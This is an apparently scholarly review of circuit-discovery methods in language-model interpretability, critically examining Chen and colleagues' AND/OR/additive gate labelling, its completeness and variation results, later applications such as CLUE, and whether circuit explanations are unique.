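At an OR gate with n senders, an algorithm can keep any one of n equally good edges. Ten OR gates with two senders each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest faithful circuits, and two of these picked at random differ at five gates on average. Chen and colleagues argue that OR gates are largely why circuits are incomplete and vary between runs. They attribute the variation to the search order in ACDC and to the starting masks in Edge Pruning.

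Bhaskar and colleagues found that the size and faithfulness of Edge Pruning's circuits hardly changed across different random starting masks. We would expect this if the runs selected between equally good edges, but similar size and faithfulness don't show whether the runs kept different edges.

With ACDC's default settings the order is fixed, so variation in which edge it keeps has to come from something else, such as the sample of prompts. Suppose ACDC examines A1 before A2 at a slightly imperfect OR gate, with τ = 0.01. If removing A1 increases the error by 0.009 on one sample, ACDC removes it and keeps A2. If removing A1 increases the error by 0.011 on another sample, ACDC keeps it and then removes A2, because that increases the error by less than τ.

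Makou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the differences among their copying circuits. They also confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, using small transformers trained to follow two rules that relied on different components. However, they didn't sort edges into gates, so their results support redundancy in general rather than OR gates in particular.

ACDC can also return different circuits when there are no OR gates. Suppose ten additive senders contribute equally, and removing k of them raises the KL divergence by 0.001k², the quadratic growth typical of small changes. The first six removals would add 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011. With τ = 0.01, ACDC drops the first five senders it examines and keeps the other five, so changing the order can change the circuit.

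The gradient-based circuits of Méloux and colleagues are harder to explain with OR gates. A method that gives both edges of an OR gate a score of zero doesn't choose between them, yet these circuits changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. The researchers attribute this instability to edge scores, which vary from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly. Averaging the scores over a finite sample and applying a cut-off then turns small differences into different circuits. Their exact measurements cover only IOI and the year task in GPT-2 small.

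*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports variation that goes beyond interchangeable edges. It varies the discovery objective, ablation method, output measure and prompt sample, among other choices. The circuits were more alike than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. But agreement in how they functioned was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing a different edge at a perfect OR gate wouldn't change what the circuit does, but changing the objective or ablation method might. This result is therefore weaker evidence about repeated runs with the same settings.

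The evidence on incompleteness is also mixed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that EAP-IG found in each of four models, then ran EAP-IG again. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness, which is evidence against a compact backup elsewhere in the graph. According to the paper, the test could miss redundancy spread over many edges. The test could also miss a second sender to an OR gate if removing the circuit cut the receiver's only route to the output.

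Circuits can also be incomplete because they omit components that work against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC missed the negative name movers on IOI when they used logit difference as the metric, and that with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. OR gates don't explain this omission.

OR gates therefore cause some of the variation in greedy search and learned masks, but these studies don't show that they are the main cause. A more direct test would keep the prompts fixed, vary only the search order or starting masks, and identify the edges that replace one another. If those edges share a receiver and the four-run test gives an r near −1 with small damage from each edge alone, they form an OR gate.

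Taking the union of shuffled runs can also recover the missing edges. If each run picks one edge of a two-sender OR gate at random, five runs together include both edges with a probability of 15/16. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that most runs select, which helps find a stable core but can delete OR gates. With three interchangeable senders, each appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority rule tends to drop all three. Repeating ACDC is also slow, as Bhaskar and colleagues needed more than five hours for one run on 200 IOI prompts.

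## Labelling every edge of a circuit with a gate type

Noising finds all the edges of an AND gate and denoising finds all the edges of an OR gate, so an edge found only by noising should belong to an AND gate, and an edge found only by denoising should belong to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues use this to label every edge of a circuit without testing pairs of components. They tested the method on three tasks in GPT-2 small. The labelled edges partly behave as the definitions predict, but some of the supporting results follow from how the method works.

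### The labelling rule

A researcher runs the same discovery algorithm twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compares the two circuits.

| In the noising circuit | In the denoising circuit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | AND |
| no | yes | OR |
| yes | yes | additive |

An edge in neither circuit gets no label. The second run at most doubles the computation.

The rule records only whether an edge is in each circuit, so it ignores the size of the effects. Name mover 9.9 changed the logit difference by 2.575 under denoising and by 0.294 under noising. If an edge had these two effects, the rule would label it additive with a cut-off of 0.2 and OR with a cut-off of 0.5.

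### Searching in both directions at once

Chen and colleagues also combine the two searches to produce a single circuit. Let P(x) be the full model's output on the clean prompt and P(x̃) its output on the corrupted one. Let P_C be the output when only the edges in circuit C carry clean activations, and P_G∖C the output when only the edges outside C do. The combined search looks for the circuit, within a limit on its size, that minimises

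D(P(x) ‖ P_C) + D(P(x̃) ‖ P_G∖C)

where D is the KL divergence, averaged over prompts. The first term is small if the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. The second is small if corrupting the circuit's edges makes the rest of the model behave as it does on the corrupted prompt.

Each algorithm combines the two directions in its own way. ACDC adds the two increases in error and keeps an edge if the sum reaches the threshold τ. EAP adds the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues train one set of masks for each direction and average them, because the gradients from the two objectives can interfere when a single set is trained on both.

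The next table applies these rules to the earlier toy units, in which each additive sender contributes 1. ACDC's error here is the change in the unit's output. The scores are deduced from the rules, not taken from the paper.

| Combined score | Two AND edges | Two OR edges | Two additive edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, sum of errors | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| EAP, sum of estimates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
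| Edge Pruning, average mask | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 |

The combined score doesn't distinguish AND from OR, so a researcher still needs the separate results to label the edges. The score also favours additive edges, because they contribute to it in both directions. If the circuit is limited to a fixed number of edges, EAP selects an additive edge before an AND or OR edge with the same effect in one direction.

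### Why the two circuits should be about the same size

Suppose a model has 20 AND edges, 20 OR edges and 60 additive edges that matter for a task. If the noising circuit has 80 edges and holds all the AND and additive ones, and the denoising circuit has 80 and holds all the OR and additive ones, the labels are correct. But if the researcher limits the denoising circuit to 60 edges and it loses 20 additive ones, those 20 appear only in the noising circuit. The rule labels them AND, so half of the 40 edges with that label are actually additive.

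Chen and colleagues measure this problem with a misalignment score for each of the two sets. For the AND set, the score is

E[D(C_AND∖i ‖ C_AND∖{i, j})] − E[D(C\*∖i\* ‖ C\*∖{i\*, j\*})]

Here i and j are two edges into the same receiver, C\* is the AND set after removing some subcircuit, and i\* and j\* are a pair of edges from C\*. The first term is the further change in output from removing a second edge after the first. It should be near zero for an AND gate, because removing one edge already disables the gate, and larger for an additive gate. The OR score compares the full set with a reduced set, first with one edge removed from each and then with two. The score is the difference between the two results, plus 1.5 to keep it positive.

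For IOI, Chen and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges. The AND score was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising circuit, and the OR score was high when it was much larger. Across three algorithms and three tasks, the sum of the scores was lowest when the noising circuit was 1.03 to 1.12 times the size of the denoising circuit. They round this ratio to 1:1 and use circuits of about equal size.

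The AND score may underestimate contamination, however. If the mislabelled additive edges are spread evenly through the AND set, the reduced set should contain about the same proportion of them. Subtracting the reduced set's term would then cancel much of the contamination the score is meant to measure. The first term alone would be a more direct measure.

### Removing one edge or two

To check the labels on IOI, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges with the same label from a receiver and measured the change in KL divergence. They repeated this 30 times for each receiver, using labels from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two additive edges had a much larger effect than removing one.

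They also give all four states for one example of each gate. The values are zero when both edges are ablated, so each value shows how much effect the intact edges restore. The last row adds the interaction ratio r, calculated from their figures.

| Edges intact | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| only the first | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| only the second | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
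| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | +0.88 | −0.93 | −0.05 |

These ratios are close to the ideal values of +1, −1 and 0. However, as shown earlier, KL divergence is a poor scale for judging additivity.

The check also overlaps with the tests used to assign the labels. An edge gets the AND label because noising it changes the output and denoising it does not. In an isolated gate with two senders, those results already determine the output with both edges intact, with either one intact and with neither, so the check measures the same states again. In a real model, the check also tests whether two particular edges depend on each other or each depends on something else. Choosing the labels on one set of prompts and checking them on another would make the test more independent.

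### Completeness

Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges on IOI, the year task and a syntactic agreement task, in which the model should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". The next table gives the KL divergence on IOI after removing the circuit from GPT-2 small. A higher value means the circuit is more complete by the removal test.

| Algorithm | Edges | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
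|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.46 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The combined circuits did better than the noising circuits at every size, and the gain was usually largest for EAP. This fits the prediction that EAP finds no OR edges by noising. Removing 5,000 edges lowered task accuracy to 0.29 for EAP's noising circuit and to 0.09 for its combined circuit.

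Most of the improvement comes from denoising. At all six sizes, the combined circuits exceeded the denoising circuits by at most 0.13 in KL divergence, and most of the reported margins of error are 0.1 or 0.2. The improvement over noising is also partly built into the objective, because its second term rewards circuits whose removal makes the model behave as it does on the corrupted prompt. This improvement shows that the search achieves what it optimises for, but is weaker evidence that the search has found OR gates.

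A different result in the paper's appendix is better evidence. Chen and colleagues also ran the older subset test of Wang and colleagues, which is harder to satisfy by leaving out edges. They ran it mainly to show how much its scores vary. With 30 random subsets, the average difference (lower is better) was 0.3 for their method, compared with 1.2 for ACDC, 1.3 for EAP and 1.6 for Edge Pruning. The margins of error were 0.2 for their method and 0.6 or 0.7 for the others, so the gap is fairly large.

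They also tried a small unlearning experiment on harmful responses. Removing the circuit found by the combined method reduced accuracy at reproducing those responses from 92.74% to 13.21%, compared with 29.17% for EAP and 31.44% for Edge Pruning. This supports the claim that the combined circuit covers more of the mechanism. But an unlearning method must also preserve other abilities, which this experiment didn't measure.

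### Faithfulness

At equal size, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. With EAP, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising circuits.

In a preprint of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that logically complete circuits are mainly a theoretical contribution. They acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones, which makes it hard to show an advantage over current work. The conference version omits this acknowledgement.

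According to the method's own theory, extra OR edges don't make a circuit more faithful, so it is reasonable that its circuits match the noising circuits at the same size without improving on them. But this result gives no direct evidence that the labels are correct.

### Variation between runs

Chen and colleagues tested whether including all the gates makes circuits more repeatable by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds for each setting. They measured the Hamming distance between each pair of circuits, which is the number of edges that appear in only one of the two. The table gives the average distance between noising circuits minus the average distance between combined circuits, on IOI.

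| Edges | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The combined circuits varied less in every case, including on the other two tasks. The reduction in variation grows with circuit size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the larger number of OR gates, but it is roughly proportional to size. For Edge Pruning, the reduction is 8.4% of the number of edges at 100 edges and 10.2% at 5,000, while for ACDC it falls from 3.4% to 2.5%.

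The reduction is also modest. Replacing one edge with another adds 2 to the Hamming distance, so a reduction of 509.5 means about 255 fewer replacements among 5,000 edges, or 5% of the circuit. The paper reports only differences between the averages, so we can't tell how much the combined circuits still vary.

The Edge Pruning result may have a simpler explanation, since averaging two sets of masks reduces random variation even if the model has no OR gates. Chen and colleagues could test this by averaging masks from two noising runs with different seeds. If that reduced the Hamming distance by the same amount, OR gates would not be needed to explain the result.

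### What the labelled edges connect

Chen and colleagues mapped the gates that ACDC found on IOI to the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the attention heads.

- AND edges into the same receiver usually came from heads with different functions. Induction heads received edges from duplicate token heads and previous token heads, and name movers received edges from S-inhibition heads and induction heads.
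- OR edges into the same receiver almost always came from heads with the same function. Several induction heads fed an S-inhibition head, for example, and several S-inhibition heads fed a backup name mover.
- Additive edges often involved MLPs and combined early and late layers. The three name movers formed an additive gate at the output.

OR gates usually connected nearby layers, while additive gates spanned the longest distances. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AND gates combine functions that must work together, and that the OR gates combine interchangeable sources of one function.

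This makes sense, but it describes one set of circuits from one task. The paper doesn't report how often randomly chosen edges into the same receivers would share a function. Heads with the same function tend to be in nearby layers, so the observation about layers may largely repeat the one about functions. The AND gate at the induction heads is unexpected because, in Wang and colleagues' account, duplicate token heads and induction heads feed into the S-inhibition heads by separate routes. A four-run test on the edges into an induction head would show whether those edges really interact.

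The IOI prompts also limit what the method can find. The corrupted prompts replace only the second "John", so the labels can't show that a name mover needs both the identity of "Mary" and the S-inhibition signal.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much KL divergence changed when they replaced whole gates. Additive gates contributed most, while AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. The order was the same when they divided each gate's effect equally among its edges.

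The labelling rule probably explains part of this result. An additive edge has to be important enough to enter both circuits, while an AND or OR edge needs to enter only one. This selection could make the edges labelled additive stronger, even if the true gate types had equal effects on average.

### What the reported proportions count

If the noising and denoising circuits contain the same number of edges, the rule must label equally many edges AND and OR. This is a deduction from the definitions. Each circuit consists of the shared edges plus the edges that only it contains, so

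number of AND edges − number of OR edges = size of noising circuit − size of denoising circuit

For example, if two circuits have 5,000 edges each and share 3,000 of them, the result is 3,000 additive edges, 2,000 AND edges and 2,000 OR edges. The overlap shows how many edges are additive, but the balance between AND and OR only reflects the circuit sizes that the researcher chose.

The gate counts reported by Chen and colleagues describe the combined circuit, limited to a fixed number of edges, as the paper's caption states. The paper gives AND, OR and additive counts for 36 circuits, covering three algorithms, three tasks and sizes of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 edges. The AND and OR counts are unequal in all 36, which doesn't match two circuits of exactly the stated size. In 34, the three counts add up exactly to the stated size. The other two totals are 584 instead of 500 and 5,040 instead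 of 5,000, which may be misprints.

They could still come from two smaller circuits of similar size whose union is the combined circuit. For Edge Pruning on IOI at 5,000 edges, there are 2,833 additive edges, and 1,247 and 920 edges with the other two labels. Adding the additive edges to each of the other two groups gives implied sizes of 4,080 and 3,753 edges for the original circuits, a ratio of 1.09:1. Across all the Edge Pruning circuits, the implied sizes differ by 2% to 18%. This fits a loose version of the equal-size rule, but the paper's procedure for Edge Pruning averages the masks instead of taking a union.

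These proportions are weak evidence of how common each gate is in GPT-2 small. Additive edges make up 57–60% of the 5,000-edge circuits from Edge Pruning, but at most 43% of those from ACDC. Chen and colleagues conclude that the proportions depend closely on the algorithm. They suggest that Edge Pruning finds fewer AND and OR edges because it evaluates edges individually, so a gate's effect is split among its edges.

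Some labels could also come from ordinary variation between circuits. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.561 between circuits from redrawn samples of prompts, without switching between noising and denoising. If two such circuits were the same size, the labelling rule would make 56% of their combined edges additive, 22% AND and 22% OR, even though the differences had nothing to do with gates. Those circuits came from other algorithms and a wider set of models, so the figure isn't directly comparable to results for GPT-2 small. A useful control would be to apply the rule to two noising circuits from different seeds or samples and count the edges labelled AND or OR.

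### The edge that both searches keep

A more serious problem arises when greedy search finds only part of a gate. At an OR gate, noising with ACDC keeps one edge and denoising keeps all of them. The edge that noising keeps is therefore in both circuits, so the rule mislabels it as additive. The same happens at an AND gate when denoising keeps one edge. This is also a deduction, but it follows directly from Chen and colleagues' results for single gates.

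The table applies the rule to their example circuit from the previous section, assuming that ACDC examines A1 before A2 and A3 before A4.

| Edge | Noising | Denoising | Label | Actual gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → B1 | kept | dropped | AND | AND |
| A2 → B1 | kept | kept | additive | AND |
| A3 → B2 | dropped | kept | OR | OR |
| A4 → B2 | kept | kept | additive | OR |

In a gate with n senders, one sender edge gets the wrong label, so half of the sender edges are mislabelled when a gate has two senders. A circuit made only of two-sender AND and OR gates, in equal numbers, would have 25% of its sender edges labelled AND, 25% OR and 50% additive, although it contains no additive gates.

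The removal check would tend to miss these errors because it compares edges with the same label and receiver. In the example, no receiver has two edges with the same label, so the check would have no pair to test. In a three-sender OR gate, it could test the two edges labelled OR but not the third, which would be the only edge labelled additive at that receiver.

Edge Pruning has the same problem when its penalty leaves one OR edge after noising or one AND edge after denoising. Runs that start from different masks may mislabel different edges.

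At a perfect AND or OR gate, EAP finds both edges in one direction and neither in the other, so both get the correct label. Its drawback is that its gradient estimates are inaccurate in trained models.

ACDC could also avoid the problem by testing each edge with both noising and denoising before deciding whether to keep it. At an OR gate, corrupting the first edge in the clean run (noising) has no effect, but cleaning it in the corrupted run (denoising) turns the receiver on. ACDC would therefore keep the edge and restore both runs before testing the next one. Each OR edge would then have an effect only under denoising, and each AND edge only under noising. A researcher could label the edges by which test has an effect, instead of comparing two finished circuits.

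| Labelling method | Two-sender AND or OR gate | Do equal circuit sizes force equal AND and OR counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Two ACDC searches | one edge wrongly labelled additive | yes |
| Two Edge Pruning searches | one edge wrongly labelled additive | yes |
| Two EAP searches | both edges labelled correctly | yes |
| One ACDC search with both effects recorded | both edges labelled correctly | no |

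The last method is a proposal that follows from the combined rule. Chen and colleagues define their labels by comparing two circuits, even though their combined ACDC search calculates both effects.

### Later uses of the labels

Two later papers use the labels on larger models, but both teams overlap with the original one. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

*CLUE* labels edges using Edge Pruning, then translates the circuits into logical formulas. A solver looks for components to change so that the model forgets harmful information but retains other abilities. Components that would have to be both changed and kept count as conflicts. One test on Zephyr-7B measured forgetting of information useful for cyberattacks and retention of sentiment recognition. CLUE scored 0.733 for forgetting and 0.91 for retention, compared with 0.708 and 0.771 for WAGLE, a method that selects weights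 by their estimated influence. CLUE changed 58% of the parameters, while WAGLE changed 90%.

These results show that the whole procedure can be useful, but not that the gate labels are correct. The main ablation experiments change the groups of components and the training losses, but don't compare the gate labels with random labels or with labels that give every gate the same type.

The surviving-edge problem could also create false conflicts. Suppose the ability to be forgotten needs A AND B, while the ability to be retained needs A OR B. Changing one component and keeping the other satisfies both requirements, as *CLUE* notes. But if only the edge from B survives in both circuits, it gets an additive label in each. The method's rule for additive senders would then require B to be both changed and kept, although the true gates don't require this. *CLUE* classifies 32–44% of components as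 conflicts in the cyberattack experiments before unlearning, but it's unclear how many of those come from wrong labels.

*Navigating by Old Maps* uses the same labels to count conflicts between tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. It measures how circuits change at 20 points in each of 10 passes through the training data. The important components shifted during training, more in attention than in the MLPs. They shifted even on a gender task where the model began with over 85% accuracy. The paper doesn't test the accuracy of the gate labels, but its results suggest repeating the labelling after fine-tuning, since the edges that matter may have changed.

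## Combinations that the three gates do not describe

The labelling rule places every edge it keeps in an AND, OR or additive gate. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three. This is true algebraically if additive shares can be negative. Let A and B be 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. An AND gate is the product AB, and an OR gate is A + B − AB. The Möbius expansion writes any table of ablation results as a constant plus a weighted sum of products of such variables. But this works for any set of numbers, so the formula need not match anything inside the network. A single receiver and its senders may fit none of the three gates, even when the combination is simple.

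### Nested gates and majorities

One receiver could be on if A and B are both intact or if C is intact, which is (A AND B) OR C. Another could be on if at least two of its three senders are intact, which is a two-out-of-three majority.

| A | B | C | (A AND B) OR C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
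| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As shown earlier, patching one sender of the nested gate at a time finds only C, and only by denoising. In the majority gate it misses all three senders, because noising one leaves the receiver on and denoising one leaves it off.

One MLP layer can produce either pattern with two neurons. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 from x = 2 onwards. It computes the majority if x = A + B + C, and the nested gate if x = A + B + 2C. Researchers often treat an MLP layer as a single node, so the graph may contain no separate AND and OR nodes.

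Labels based on single patches mark C as OR and leave A and B unlabelled. An OR gate needs at least two senders, so a lone OR edge at a receiver is a sign that something is missing. There is no such sign with the majority. Two ACDC searches that examine A, B and C in that order both drop A and keep B and C, so the rule labels B and C additive. A four-run test on B and C gives an interaction ratio r of −1 (OR) if A is intact and +1 (AND) if A is ablated.

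If a researcher already suspects three senders, the full table takes eight runs per prompt. Without candidates, the researcher can find both patterns by noising every pair of senders, which takes 190 runs for a receiver with 20 senders. The nested gate needs fewer runs because denoising finds C. The researcher can then ablate C and noise each of the other 19 senders again, which takes 20 runs including the new baseline. This shortcut does not work for the majority, because denoising one sender at a time finds none of them.

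The IOI circuit may contain a nested gate, (A AND B) OR C, because its duplicate token heads (C) deliver the same signal as the chain of previous token heads (A) and induction heads (B) that Wang and colleagues describe. If the gate were perfect and each role had one head, noising any single head would not change the logit difference. But in the measurements described earlier, noising 4.11, 5.5 or 3.0, one head from each role, clearly lowered it. The two routes therefore seem to strengthen each other's signal more than they substitute for each other. Ablating whole roles in all eight combinations would be a better test, since each role has several heads.

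### Inhibition

At an AND gate, an OR gate or an additive gate with positive shares, restoring a sender never lowers the output. Restoring an inhibiting sender does lower it. In the table, B does this either by subtracting a fixed amount or by halving whatever A contributes.

| A | B | B subtracts 0.5 | B halves A's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
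| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | r | 0 | −1 |

Subtraction is an additive gate with a negative share. Halving is a weak form of A AND NOT B, which none of the three gates describes. Halving has the same ratio as a perfect OR gate, but ablating B raises the output, which doesn't happen at an OR gate. A researcher who has already ablated A and B separately in the clean run can distinguish subtraction from halving with one more run, in which both are ablated.

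The negative name movers in IOI show both kinds of inhibition. As shown earlier, head 10.7 lowers the logit difference even in a corrupted run, so it subtracts from the total. But ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halves the harm 10.7 does. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found the same for head 11.10, whose harm fell from 0.83 to 0.41. After they ablated the three name movers, 10.7 helped the right answer by 0.27. Head 10.7 can therefore be described as contributing a fixed negative amount only while the heads it responds to are intact.

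Negative components also distort faithfulness scores. Suppose six heads act independently. Four each add 2 to the logit difference, and the other two each subtract 2.

| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 4 | 100% |
| the four helpful heads | 8 | 200% |
| two of the helpful heads | 4 | 100% |

The last circuit omits four of the six heads and still has a perfect score. Completeness tests don't detect the omission either. The missing heads contribute 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0, so removing the circuit from the model leaves a total contribution of 0. The outputs of the circuit and the model also stay equal when a researcher removes any subset of the circuit's heads from both.

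Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem and call it unsolved. KL divergence is a partial remedy because it penalises the circuit that overshoots. It penalises the two-head circuit only if the missing heads' effects don't cancel on some prompts or if those heads change the scores of other tokens. Noising the heads one at a time would expose all four missing heads, since each changes the logit difference by 2. A researcher who has already patched every head needs no extra runs, but must keep the signs of the effects and the heads whose removal improves the answer.

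### Exclusive-or

An exclusive-or (XOR) receiver is on if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two neurons can compute it as ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), where x = A + B. A and B are the senders' values on a prompt, and ablation sets them to zero.

| Clean A, B | Both intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | two inhibitors |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | only A matters |
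| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | only B matters |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither matters |
| average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | OR |

The apparent gate depends on which state is clean. If all four kinds of prompt are equally common, the averages match a perfect OR gate, although no single prompt does. Patching from a corrupted prompt gives no change to trace if the corruption flips both inputs, because the output stays the same. If the corruption flips only one input, the other appears to play no part.

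To detect an exclusive-or, the researcher has to test prompts of all four kinds and look at each kind separately. The four-run test on one prompt of each kind takes 16 runs. Writing prompts in which the two inputs vary independently is harder, because it requires a good guess about what the inputs represent.

### From additive to AND

Even among gates that fit the scheme, the types have no sharp boundaries. The unit ReLU(A1 + A2 − b) is additive at b = 0 and an AND gate at b = 1. Between these values, its output is 1 − b with one sender intact and 2 − b with both, so r = b/(2 − b).

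| b | One sender intact | Both intact | r | One sender's share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.14 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

There is a similar range between additive and OR gates. A unit whose output rises with the sum and then stays flat is additive if the output flattens at 2, an OR gate if it flattens at 1, and something in between if it flattens between 1 and 2.

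For two equal senders, r = 1 − 2s, where s is the share of the full effect that one sender produces alone. A researcher can use this formula to choose a cut-off for r. If a pair counts as an AND gate when r is at least 0.5, one sender alone can still produce up to 25% of the full effect, while a cut-off of 0.8 lowers that limit to 10%. The stricter cut-off makes more sense if the researcher will use the label to disable a behaviour by cutting one edge.

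Any cut-off will separate some pairs that are nearly alike, so each ratio should appear with its label. The ratio was +0.28 for heads 5.5 and 8.6, and −0.55 for the name movers and their backups as two groups. With cut-offs at ±0.5, the first pair is additive and the second is OR, but with cut-offs at ±0.8 the second is no longer OR. Choosing the cut-offs in advance, with a band between them for unlabelled pairs, prevents a researcher from adjusting them to fit the results.

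The ratio can still be the same for senders that differ in their individual effects. For example, r is 0.5 if one sender alone produces half of the effect and the other alone produces none, or if each alone produces a quarter. Reporting the four outputs distinguishes these cases and requires no further runs.

### Whether a description is unique

The nested gate (A AND B) OR C has the same truth table as (A OR C) AND (B OR C), so even ablating every combination of senders can't distinguish the two descriptions. They differ in their intermediate steps, and a researcher has to find and patch the components that carry those steps to tell them apart. If two neurons compute the whole function from a sum, as above, neither description matches the steps in the network.

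Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many descriptions fit a trained network. (Méloux also led the study of resampled circuits described earlier.) They trained MLPs on logic functions, keeping most of them small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched for explanations in two ways:

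- Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for thresholds that split each neuron's activations into 0 and 1, so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on its inputs.
- Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. When they replaced those neurons' activations with values from another input, the output had to change exactly as the formula predicted.

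The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm search covered only two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network, including at least one for each.

These totals count a circuit and a larger one that contains it separately, so they are not totals of independent mechanisms. A single circuit can also have several interpretations, and one from another exclusive-or network has 24. In 12 of them, a first-layer neuron is a NAND gate, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and the threshold is −0.003. In the other 12, the same neuron is a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0, and the threshold is 0.321. The neuron must therefore have at least three levels of activation, and its label depends on the threshold the researcher uses to separate on from off. Reporting the levels would remove this ambiguity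 without another experiment.

The other source is a state that never occurs. Two of the 24 interpretations give the second-layer neurons P and Q the same labels but give the output neuron different ones.

| Network inputs | P | Q | Output | NOT P | Q AND NOT P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never occurs | 0 | 0 | unknown | 1 | 0 |

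Both labels are correct on every input. A researcher could tell them apart by forcing P and Q below their thresholds in one run, although the network never reaches that state on its own. Such interventions don't remove every ambiguity, since the algorithm search already uses them and still found valid placements in this network for four of the 56 formulas it tried.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

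Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. With the width fixed at three, the number of explanations fell as the network learned more logic gates at once, up to four, and didn't change significantly beyond that. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it's unclear which effect would dominate.

The test on a larger network doesn't settle whether the problem disappears at scale. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits, but they searched only its last layers, which had three neurons each and a single output. They acknowledge that toy networks may not represent language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

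They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. They cite a dispute over whether interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of one method replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and justify leaving components out.

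The copying circuits of Makou and colleagues are a partial counterexample from language models, since circuits with different edges mostly shared a core that produced nearly all of their effect. An exhaustive search is impossible even in GPT-2 small, but a researcher can look for a rival description by repeating the circuit search with a different order or different starting masks. Each attempt requires one more search and the tests that the original circuit passed. A rival that passes them shows that the description isn't unique, but the description may not be unique even if no rival is found.
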